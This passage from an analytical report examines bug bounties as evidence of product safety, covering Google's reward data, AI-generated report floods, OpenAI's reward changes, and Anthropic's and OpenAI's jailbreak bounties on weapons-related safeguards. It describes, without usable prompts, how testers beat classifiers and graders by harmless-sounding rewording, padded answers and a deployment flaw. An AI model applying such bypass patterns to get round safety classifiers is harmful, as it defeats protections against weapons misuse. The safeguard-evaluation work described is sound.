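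A reward increase can be worth the money even when elasticity is low. Google's monthly spending on high-severity bugs rose from about $23,000 to $116,000, and the company received about five more of them a month. If the higher rewards brought in all five, each extra bug cost about $17,000, which may be cheap for a serious flaw. But more than half of the extra money went to higher rewards for the ten or so bugs a month that Google was already getting.

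### Veterans and newcomers

Testers who had submitted a report before July 2024 accounted for much of the increase in valuable bugs. The share of bugs in Tier 2, Google's ordinary applications, fell from about 29% to 14%. The higher rewards seem to have moved testers' attention to more valuable targets. A developer that raises its top rewards and then gets fewer medium-value reports should not conclude that its product has fewer medium-value flaws.

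Newcomers accounted for a large part of the rise in the total. About the same number joined each month as before, and the vast majority never found a valid bug. The difference came from a small group who found many more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None of this group came from another Google programme. They may have been more skilled, worked harder because of the pay, or moved over from other companies' bounty programmes. The data are not enough to separate these explanations.

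Wang and colleagues suggest that bounties attract two kinds of people. Professionals earn a good part of their income from bounties and choose targets by how much they pay. Incidental researchers come across a bug while using a product and need only enough money to make writing the report worthwhile. If this is right, a larger reward mostly buys more work from professionals, and an unclaimed large reward is better evidence than an unclaimed small one, as theory would suggest. Google's data don't show how many hours of testing a given reward buys.

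### What else could explain the change

Google's software changes constantly, so there may have been more bugs to find in late 2024. Six months of data may also understate the effect of the increase, because valuable bugs can take months to find and news of the higher rewards may have spread slowly. Wang and colleagues knew of no major change in rewards at Google's main rivals during the study, but they could not check every programme, or the exploit brokers, which are companies that buy working attacks. Brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounties do, for a much narrower range of flaws.

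The total kept rising until at least September 2025, but Tier 0 and high-merit bugs tapered off, perhaps because testers had already found the easier ones. By then many testers were using AI tools, other companies had raised their rewards, and Google had added AI products to one of the comparison programmes. The later figures are therefore little help in judging the 2024 increase.

### From software bugs to model flaws

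Google could count bugs because each one went to a product team as a separate problem to fix. OpenAI's first bounty, launched in 2023, excluded model safety issues because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. By March 2026 OpenAI was paying for some safety flaws, but for those outside its listed categories it still wanted reports that pointed to "discrete remediation steps".

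An elasticity is hard to calculate without a clear unit for counting flaws. Suppose the museum triples its reward for jailbreaks and receives twelve instead of four. If all twelve involve pretending to be a teacher who needs the quiz answers, the museum could count twelve flaws or one. Depending on which it chose, it would conclude that testers had responded strongly to the money or not at all.

Severity is also harder to judge for a jailbreak than for a conventional bug. Google's tier depends mainly on which system a bug is in, which reviewers can look up. A jailbreak's severity depends on how often the attack works and on how much the model's answer would help someone do harm, which may take a specialist to assess. Companies also disagree about who is responsible for prompt injections. GitHub generally pays nothing for a report of one hidden in material that the user chose to give an AI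 tool, because it considers that the user's responsibility. OpenAI may pay for a similar attack on one of its own agents.

Testers gradually use up the supply of software bugs, as they may have done with Google's Tier 0 bugs in 2025. But repairs to a model are often incomplete, so testers could keep earning rewards for new versions of an old attack, and the number of valid reports might not fall even as the product improved.

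AI bounties may also attract different people from software bounties. Few researchers moved between Google's own programmes, probably because each covers different software, and skill at finding web bugs may be of little use for jailbreaking a chatbot. Larger rewards would probably draw skilled testers towards the most valuable model flaws too, but there is no good reason to expect the same elasticities as in Google's programmes.

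### The flood of AI-generated reports

Wang and colleagues chose 2024 partly because few people were yet using AI to find bugs. By early 2026, AI-generated reports had become a serious problem for Google's open-source bounty, one of the two comparison programmes. Many described invented ways of triggering a bug, or bugs with little effect on security. In March, Google began to require better proof with reports to that bounty, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026).

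Real findings can overwhelm a programme as well. A month later the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in widely used open-source software, paused its payouts. In Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne explains that AI had made discovery faster and broader, and the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted. Node.js, one of the projects affected, kept accepting reports but could no longer pay for them.

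GitHub (2026) restructured its bounty from 27 July, citing its growing queue of reports. It made its invitation-only scheme permanent and cut the rewards available to everyone else.

| Severity | Public reward | Invitation-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), GitHub had previously paid anyone $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical flaw, and its new public rewards were at most half the old ones at every level. In an earlier post, GitHub had said it welcomed testers who used AI, provided they checked the results and sent a working demonstration. It complained about reports that showed no real security impact, and about long AI-written ones in which the finding was hard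 to locate.

Google's demand for better proof evidently did not solve its problem. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that the programme stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on 1 October. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. According to Poireault (2026) in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, the programme had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw, and it remained open for reports about the software supply chain. Keverenge (2026) noted in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google had spent much of the year praising AI for making bug hunting more productive.

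None of these companies published what triage costs them, but the cost per valid report can grow quickly as the share of valid reports falls. Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour and takes an hour to check a report. If half of the reports are valid, the developer spends $200 on checking for each valid one. If one in fifty is valid, it spends $5,000, as much as GitHub's public reward for a high-severity flaw. Meanwhile, a tester who can generate a report for $1 profits from a $2,000 reward even if reviewers accept only one report in a thousand. Wang and colleagues found that higher rewards did not bring a surge of new testers in 2024, but writing a plausible report took more work then.

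A backlog also weakens a bounty as evidence of product integrity, because a developer could truthfully announce before release that it had confirmed no serious flaws while hundreds of reports waited unread.

Some bug bounty programmes have remained manageable despite AI. *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers, an average of about $35,600 each, as AI-assisted reporting grew.

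### Why OpenAI raised its rewards

In November 2026 OpenAI increased its rewards for security flaws to encourage independent researchers to look for them. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Researchers could now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one.

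The $100,000 figure was not new. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* describes an earlier increase to that level from $20,000. The new maximum comes from bonuses that multiply the base reward. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the calculation for an exceptional flaw in ChatGPT. The reward is multiplied by 1.30 if the affected feature is recent, by 1.15 for a high-quality report, and by a loyalty bonus that works out at another 1.15 for the top tier of researchers:

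$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925.

OpenAI pays the quality bonus because it considers a flaw easier to repair when a reliable demonstration isolates the bug and shows when an attacker can exploit it. The bonus should also save triage time. Punto Informatico describes OpenAI's earlier rewards as rather low compared with its competitors', and mentions that researchers at Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a flaw that let people read private chats.

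Besides offering bounties, OpenAI has its engineers use its own models to find flaws and test repairs. In the security sprint it announced with the new rewards, researchers from the firm Cathedral will attack its systems with the same models. As these searches improve, the flaws left for bounty hunters should become harder to find, and a fixed reward will buy fewer of them.

### Setting the reward

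Google's results support spending extra reward money on the most serious flaws. GitHub already pays the public 40 times as much for a critical flaw as for a low-severity one. It gives branded merchandise instead of money for reports that lead to a fix but show no significant risk. An AI model developer would have to define severity before testing starts, for example by the danger of the subject and the reliability of the attack, so that testers could tell what their work might earn. If it wanted to make any claim about medium-severity flaws, it would also have to pay enough for them that some testers would look for them.

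The reward also has to compete with a skilled tester's other options. OpenAI's public safety bounty pays up to $7,500, Quinn reported for the news site Digit, while its security bounty had a maximum of $100,000 at the time. At the $125 an hour that Schneier used in 1998, $7,500 pays for 60 hours of work and $100,000 for 800. Anyone able to find both kinds of flaw would usually do better to look for security flaws, so a lack of reports to the safety bounty would be weak evidence that the models are safe. Private campaigns for universal jailbreaks pay more, but only to the testers they admit. Matching what exploit brokers pay for every kind of flaw would be very expensive and probably unnecessary, since brokers want only certain kinds.

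Limiting poor reports without losing good newcomers is harder. GitHub allows people without a sufficient track record up to four initial submissions. They can qualify for the invitation-only scheme with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. But a newcomer who finds a critical flaw gets a third of what an established researcher would get for the same flaw. Google's increase worked partly by attracting a few very productive newcomers, and GitHub's lower public rewards may deter such people.

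OpenAI's bonuses penalise newcomers much less. Without a loyalty bonus, a newcomer who sent an excellent report of the same exceptional ChatGPT flaw would earn $149,500, or 87% of the maximum. But high rewards for everyone also attract people who send large numbers of generated reports, so OpenAI will need another way to filter them.

For attacks on a model, software could do part of the filtering. A developer could run each submitted attack twenty times and send a person only those that succeed often enough, so that a newcomer's report gets the same check as a veteran's. The cut-off should be below ten, because an attack that works half the time would succeed fewer than ten times in about 41% of these tests, but fewer than six times in only about 2%. A cut-off of six would keep nearly all the attacks that meet OpenAI's 50% threshold. Specialists would still have to judge whether the model's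 answers were dangerous.

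## Developers' trials with invited testers

The fullest public record of bounties on an AI model's safeguards comes from Anthropic, which has paid outsiders to attack successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers since 2024. Anthropic trains these classifiers on large numbers of example conversations, which an AI model writes from a "constitution", a list of what the safeguard should allow and block. In the early versions, one classifier checked the user's request while another checked the model's answer as it appeared and could cut it off. OpenAI has run similar bounties but has published much less about them.

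### The prototype bounty

Anthropic announced its first trial, a bounty covering a safeguard that it had not yet deployed, on 8 August 2024. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the company was already rewarding invited researchers for finding safety issues in its released models. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), however, reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output.

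Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by prototype classifiers over two months. It described the system's design to them and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 per jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions the jailbreak answered. *Constitutional Classifiers* counts 183 of the participants as active because they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

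To tell dangerous answers from vague ones, Anthropic first put each question to a model without safeguards and listed the details that the model's answers usually contained. An AI grader then scored each tester's answer against the list. An answer passed if it scored at least half of the unguarded model's average. For most of the programme, testers could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

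None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five. Combining each tester's reports raised that maximum to six.

Anthropic usually says testers spent over 3,000 hours, which is the conservative end of its estimate. It used usage logs to work out when each tester was active, and adjusted the total using a survey of testers. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and Anthropic warns that the self-reported hours may have inflated it. The company paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour of testing.

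One reported jailbreak at first seemed to get answers to all ten questions. Anthropic traced its success to a deployment mistake that let through up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer, and did not count it as a universal jailbreak. Excluding it makes sense in a study of classifiers, but a judgement of product integrity should include such a failure, because an attacker gets the same answer whichever part of the system broke.

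The grader was easier to beat than the classifiers. In the highest-scoring reports, testers mostly reworded the questions to sound harmless or drew out very long answers that scored points through their length. Anthropic believes many of these answers were much less useful than their scores imply. The nine strong reports may therefore make the safeguard look weaker than it was, although the grader could also have missed dangerous answers that didn't match its list.

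### Safeguards that block too much

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and took a lot of computing power to run. Both problems arose because Anthropic had prioritized stopping attacks.

A classifier gives each exchange a score and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also more innocent questions. If the museum's classifier blocked every message containing the word "dinosaur", it would stop anyone from getting the dinosaur answer by name, but it would also stop visitors from asking the way to the dinosaurs. A chatbot that refused every request would pass any jailbreak bounty, so a bounty result is hard to interpret without the refusal rate of the exact system that testers attacked. Hardly anyone would want a product that refused 44% of requests, so the prototype bounty mainly shows what classifiers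 can do when usefulness is a low priority.

Anthropic then built an updated version with many more examples of harmless requests, new thresholds and smaller classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it refused 0.38 percentage points more than Claude did without classifiers, which was not a statistically significant difference. The updated version added 23.7% to computing costs. If the museum received 10,000 ordinary questions a day, the prototype would refuse about 4,400 of them, while the updated version would refuse about 38 more than Claude would without classifiers.

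Anthropic's February 2025 post describes the updated version as about as robust as the prototype, based on an automated test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. Of these, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% with the classifiers on. Paid testers had not yet attacked the updated version.

### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the new technique. Participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automated grader showed them whether each answer passed. Anthropic offered no money at first, but on 5 February it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

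Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days of Anthropic's challenge, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another's borderline because the participant had to change it for some questions and supply parts of the last answer. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions but did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. If it had planned a five-day challenge, it could truthfully have announced that nobody had passed.

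Anthropic put the effort at about 3,700 hours by 339 people, or 11 hours each on average. The 339 seem to be only those who got past the first question, so more people probably tried. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the four who passed everything needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. The average participant therefore stopped well before the shortest time in which anyone succeeded. The four accounted for about 200 hours, or 5% of the total. Without them, some 3,500 hours of testing would have ended without anyone passing everything, even though a skilled person could break the system in little more than a working week.

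The automated grader made mistakes here too. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic later found that a better grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. It rechecked the answers of two people who had failed only the last question.

The safeguard did worse than in the prototype bounty, but several conditions had also changed. The classifiers were less strict, anyone could take part, testers got much more feedback, and there were fewer questions, all about chemical weapons. Testers who succeeded on the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked. It also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a live product it could have responded to the first success.

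The successful answers were usually less complete than an unguarded model's. They averaged 6.0 on the sixth question, against 9.6 without safeguards, and scored lower on every other question except the second. But participants moved on as soon as they passed, so these scores may understate what the jailbreaks could have extracted.

### The bounty before Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic invited testers from its first bounty, and some new ones, to attack another version of the classifiers before it was deployed. Anthropic (2025) ran the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak on weapons topics, and closed the programme on 18 May. Four days later it moved the testers to a new programme on Claude Opus 4.

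In the safeguards report, published the same month, Anthropic used its bounties as part of the case that its protections met AI Safety Level 3, the company's own standard for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use such weapons. This claim was fairly modest, because Anthropic read the standard as requiring "significant obstacles" to the most likely routes to harm, and expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. A single jailbreak found in a bounty would not refute the claim, which depends on how hard such jailbreaks are to find and how quickly Anthropic can fix them.

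The bounty and other red teaming had found several methods of extracting dangerous information, though in most cases the information was of much lower quality than a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic wrote that it had effective fixes available for all of these methods. It did not state how many people took part in the May bounty, how long they worked, how many valid reports they sent, or whether the fixes were in place at release.

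Researchers tested the repair method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming, which they split by date. They had a language model write variations on attacks from the first half and trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days. The repair also raised the rate of wrongful blocks on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

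The largest trials had tested older systems. Anthropic acknowledged that its production classifiers were smaller than those in the public challenge and had to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to break. To help check this, it replayed attacks that had worked in early bounty testing. The system that had survived thousands of hours of red teaming blocked 93.1% of them, and the version proposed for release blocked 98.3%. This is good evidence that the newer system could handle old attacks, but much weaker evidence that it could handle new attacks designed for it.

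Anthropic also tried to measure how much harm a working jailbreak could do. It asked 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. One group had only internet search, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with internet search, while the group with the unguarded model did significantly better. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic cautions against assuming that other jailbreaks damage a model's answers as much. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that one type of attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, while another cut it only to 49%.

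### The continuing programme

Anthropic has run its Model Safety Bug Bounty continuously since 22 May 2025, focusing mainly on deployed systems and biological threats. It also uses the program to check whether its monitoring detects successful attacks, and sometimes to test classifiers before launch. The safeguards report lists rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 and gives a rate of $520 an hour for a tester who earns the top reward in 50 hours. That rate applies only to testers who succeed, whereas prizes in the public challenge averaged about $15 an hour across all the hours spent on it. Anthropic has since raised the maximum reward to $35,000.

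*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems that testers attacked through its bounty programme. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it passes on more than five of eight questions under the same half-marks rule.

| System | Model protected | Testers' queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Refusals of live traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
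| Last generation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production grade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last-generation system protected the same model used in the May 2025 bounty, so it was probably the version tested then or a close variant. Testers took 27 hours on average to find each of the four jailbreaks that got the model to answer everything. Some attacks worked because the system's classifiers judged requests and answers separately. Anthropic fixed this with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. This took 50% more compute to run, so Anthropic added a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In the production-grade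 system, the first stage is a simple check on the model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total extra compute at about 1%.

The two-stage system is a rare case in which a clean bounty result can be checked against other testing. Bounty testers sent it 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. According to a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result was accurate, but it did not show that the system had no universal jailbreaks.

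Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production-grade system. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours, and none that answered everything. This was the best result of the four, though the numbers are small. At the last-generation system's rate of four complete jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 on average, and none about 32% of the time. The same calculation for high-risk jailbreaks gives an average of 3.7 and about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The bounty alone therefore can't establish that the new system was harder to break than the old one.

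The results for the two later systems are only roughly comparable with earlier ones because Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their marking schemes, and shifted more of the reward towards jailbreaks that answered every question. The samples and new rewards probably helped testers find complete jailbreaks, so the later results are somewhat more impressive. The new questions could have made the task easier or harder.

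### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited testers to attack ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI then ran bounties on GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, followed by a continuing private programme. Testers apply or are invited, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the one-off bounties, a universal jailbreak had to work from a new chat, and for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 it also had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation.

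| Bounty | Start | Task | Reward for one prompt that clears every question | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Testing from 29 July 2025 | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 | $10,000 for the first team to clear all ten with several prompts; smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| GPT-5 | Testing from 16 September 2025 | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 | The same |
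| GPT-5.5 | Testing from 28 April 2026 | Five biology questions | $25,000 | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| Continuing programme, from GPT-5.6 | Announced 9 July 2026 | A predefined biology challenge | $50,000 | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |

OpenAI does not appear to have published results from any of these bounties. There is no public count of testers, hours, valid reports or payments, and no statement of whether anyone won the main prize. The invitations don't specify how much detail an answer needs to count as a success.

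Anthropic ran its prototype and May 2025 bounties before deployment. OpenAI stated in both 2025 invitations that it had already deployed the model, so those bounties could not have supported the decision to release it.

The GPT-5.5 bounty also came too late to inform the model's system card, a report on its testing and safeguards. OpenAI (2026) updated the card on 24 April, but the bounty's testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, mentions that OpenAI had launched a public bounty for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI could cite the bounty there as a sign of good practice, but it had no findings to report yet. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) also limited testing to Codex Desktop, the company's coding application, though customers could use the model in other ways.

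Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested the model's safeguards by means other than a bounty. It used expert staff, outside testers and an automated search for universal jailbreaks that took more than 700,000 GPU hours. Those hours are not comparable with hours of human work, but the search came early enough to affect the release.

Because Anthropic ran its trials early, it tested a prototype too strict to sell and, in May 2025, new classifiers on an older model. It therefore needed the automated replays to connect those trials to the system it released.

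### What a fixed set of questions measures

Both companies define success by a fixed set of questions because of how they expect a dangerous user to behave. Anthropic assumes that someone without expertise would need reliable help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, and could not tell a good answer from a bad one. *Constitutional Classifiers* illustrates this with a process of many steps, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets a partial one. The chance of ten detailed answers in a row is then 0.6%. This figure holds only if the steps are independent. In practice, an attack that works on one question is probably more likely to work on the next, and an attacker may be able to fill a gap from a textbook.

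The choice of questions strongly affects the result. In the prototype bounty, testers got the model to answer the hardest question in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. One unusually hard question can stop every jailbreak from counting as universal, even if attackers would never need the answer. Anthropic recommends choosing questions whose answers a malicious person would need, but outsiders cannot check whether secret questions meet this standard.

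The number of questions also affects how hard a prize is to win. Suppose a jailbreak has a 90% chance of success on each question, independently of the others. It would succeed on all ten questions 35% of the time and on all five questions 59% of the time. OpenAI's move from ten questions to five may therefore have made its prize easier to win, unless the new questions were harder. A change in the number of winners would not show whether the safeguards had improved.

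A developer can also end up training its safeguards on the test. If the museum used the same ten quiz questions in every bounty, its staff could gradually train the classifier to recognise those ten without protecting the rest of the quiz. Replacing half the questions, as Anthropic did, reduces this risk but makes results harder to compare over time.

When Anthropic published the prototype results, the programmer Simon Willison objected that partial jailbreaks would also reveal worrying gaps. The nine reports that passed on more than six questions support his objection. Anthropic's later measure of high-risk jailbreaks partly addresses it, because on the production-grade system it captured a jailbreak that a count of universal jailbreaks would have missed.

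A bounty for universal jailbreaks also leaves out people who combine several jailbreaks. Two participants in the public challenge obtained detailed answers to all eight questions without a universal method, and someone planning an attack would care about the answers rather than the method. OpenAI's 2025 bounties covered this case with the $10,000 prize for teams that used several prompts, but its terms for GPT-5.5 included no such prize. A universal method is still more dangerous in one respect, because its finder can publish it for unskilled people to use.

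Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against harms that need only one or two answers, though it considers these less likely in the case of such weapons. A good result in biology also doesn't show that the rest of a product is well protected. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes testing at the UK AI Security Institute in which jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, while those for other harmful content took ten minutes.

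### What a confidential result can show

In an August 2026 article for AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave criticised both companies for grading reports themselves against marking schemes that outsiders cannot see. They argue that developers have a reason to understate severity, because developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release, and writes that developers also dispute the severity of its findings.

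Anthropic has published testing hours, payments, success rates by question and several failures without revealing a usable attack, so the need to keep dangerous material secret can't justify OpenAI's publishing no figures.

Without published results, an outsider cannot tell whether anybody cleared OpenAI's questions. OpenAI doubled the reward, but on Schechter's theory a rising reward is evidence of strength only while it goes unclaimed, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone has claimed it.

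Anthropic also decides what to publish and when. It reported the outcome of the public challenge three days after it closed, when the winners already knew that they had passed. The four jailbreaks that got the last-generation system to answer everything appeared in a January 2026 paper, alongside the systems that replaced it. Waiting for a repair is normal in coordinated disclosure, but customers of the older system could not learn about those jailbreaks from the bounty while they might still have worked.

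When a result is confidential, outsiders also can't see the judgements behind it. In the public challenge, Anthropic counted one universal jailbreak, although four participants got answers to all eight questions. It explained how it classified each of the four, so a reader with a broader definition can count two, or all four. In a private bounty, the developer could have announced one universal jailbreak without outsiders knowing that the count was open to dispute.

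## Public contests, from bias bounties to attacks on AI agents

Anyone can read the rules of a public contest, and usually anyone can enter, whereas a developer that runs a private bounty decides how much outsiders learn from it. Organisers have used public contests to look for jailbreaks and unfair treatment of users. Twitter ran the first known bias bounty in 2021, on the system that cropped its users' photos.

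### Twitter's image-cropping contest

Twitter, now X, cropped photos with a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first in a picture. In October 2020 users complained of racial bias in the crops. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, the company's own study confirmed that the model treated people unequally, and in May 2021 the company began showing standard photos uncropped on phones. Twitter's bias bounty contest opened on 30 July with $7,000 in prizes, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021).

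Twitter had already conceded that its cropping model was biased when it opened the *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge*. Entrants received the model and the cropping code, and had a week to document a harm and submit code that reproduced it. Twitter asked for harms that its published study had missed, so the contest in effect tested whether the study was complete.

*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes the scoring rubric, which awarded points by type of harm. Harms that arise from natural photos earned more points than those that need a doctored image, and stereotyping, denigration and underrepresentation earned more than psychological or economic harm. Four judges then adjusted the points for the harm's severity and likelihood, the number of people affected, and the quality of the demonstration.

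The winning entry altered faces and measured how the model's predictions changed, which showed that the model favored slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces. The runner-up found that the model rarely picked out white-haired people in group photos, and the third-place entry found that it favored English over Arabic script in memes. Twitter acknowledged that its earlier work had not covered the elderly, people with disabilities or users of non-Western languages, so the contest showed that the study was incomplete.

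Several entrants reported similar harms. Twitter did not publish full counts of that overlap, which outsiders could have used to make a rough capture-recapture estimate of how many harms remained unreported. The company said it would use the rubric in its own risk assessments. It had started to abandon automatic cropping before the contest, so the bounty did not prompt that change.

The Algorithmic Justice League, an organisation that studies harms from AI, pointed out that the rubric's extra points for the number of people affected discourage entrants from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. It also criticised Twitter for not publishing the winners' scores. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment but objected that Twitter had opened a relatively unimportant algorithm rather than the ones that rank posts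 or match users to advertisements. A company risks little by testing a feature it is already withdrawing, so its willingness to do so is weak evidence about its other products.

### Bias bounties since 2021

Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounties announced up to November 2024 and found five programmes, all American.

| Organiser | What participants worked on | Who could take part | Prize money |
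|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Its image-cropping model and code | Anyone with a HackerOne account | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers, a non-profit, 2022 | 15,000 artificial images of faces, for which they built a labelling model | No known restrictions | $16,000 |
| US Department of Defense, 2024 | An open-source language model, through a chat window | Members of the public in the US | $24,000 |
| Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, from 2024 | Customers' language models | Security researchers whom Bugcrowd trusts | Depends on the severity of the bias |
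| Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, 2024 | Datasets, in three contests | Mostly anyone; one contest required adults who signed a waiver | $9,900 to $10,000 per contest |

Few of these programmes tested a product. The Bias Buccaneers asked people to build a model, and one of Humane Intelligence's contests was about where to plant trees in India. The Defense Department's contest was closer to a conventional bounty. Its winner, the security professional Keith Hoodlet, found that the language model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that superior officers were men. The research firm Forrester had predicted that many major companies would offer bias bounties in 2022, but Kucenko and colleagues found that Twitter was still the only company to have run one on its own AI tool.

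They compare the programmes using "design levers" from the Algorithmic Justice League. These are the choices an organiser makes: whether to accept reports only about organisations that have agreed to receive them, how to pay testers, when testers may publish, who may take part, who manages the reports, how long the programme runs, how wide its scope is, and how much access testers get.

Publication rules and access probably matter most to outsiders who want evidence. Twitter and the Bias Buccaneers let participants publish their findings after a set time without asking permission, which is much less restrictive than the non-disclosure agreements in Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties. Kucenko and colleagues could not establish the publication rules of the other three programmes. They class Twitter's contest as "open box" because it gave entrants more access than ordinary users had. They also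 cite a researcher, Lopez, who disagreed because entrants could see the model's scores for any image but got no real insight into how it produced them.

Opening a contest to everyone does not guarantee a broad search. Most of the public contests were open to people who couldn't code, but the winners mainly had quantitative backgrounds. The people most affected by a bias may be the least likely to enter, even though they may be the most likely to notice it. Participants in a workshop on queer perspectives also saw a conflict of interest when a company runs a bias bounty on its own system, and wanted the affected communities to own such programmes.

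### A bias claim that software can check

Twitter needed four judges and a disputed rubric to decide which harms counted. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, propose a bounty in which software evaluates the submissions. A participant must submit a rule that picks out a group of people or cases and a model that makes better predictions for that group than the existing one. The better model matters because a high error rate on a group does not by itself show that the developer could have done better. Some cases are hard for any model, such as covered faces in face recognition.

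Suppose the museum uses a model to predict which school parties will cancel their visits, and it is wrong about 20% of bookings. A participant notices that it is wrong about 40% of bookings from rural schools, which make up 10% of the total, and submits a model that is wrong about only 25% of them. If μ is the group's share of all cases and Δ is the reduction in its error rate, the overall improvement is

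μ × Δ = 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points. The museum's software checks this on held-out data, which participants have never seen. If the improvement is real, the software starts to use the new model for rural schools and keeps the old one for everybody else. The overall error rate falls to 18.5%, and no other school gets worse predictions. When groups overlap, a later fix could undo an earlier one, so a fuller version of the algorithm checks for this and keeps the error for each earlier group from rising by more than a small amount.

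The museum can also cap its spending in advance. If it pays $1,000 for each percentage point of overall improvement, this participant earns $1,500. All participants together can earn at most $20,000, because the error rate starts at 20% and cannot fall below zero.

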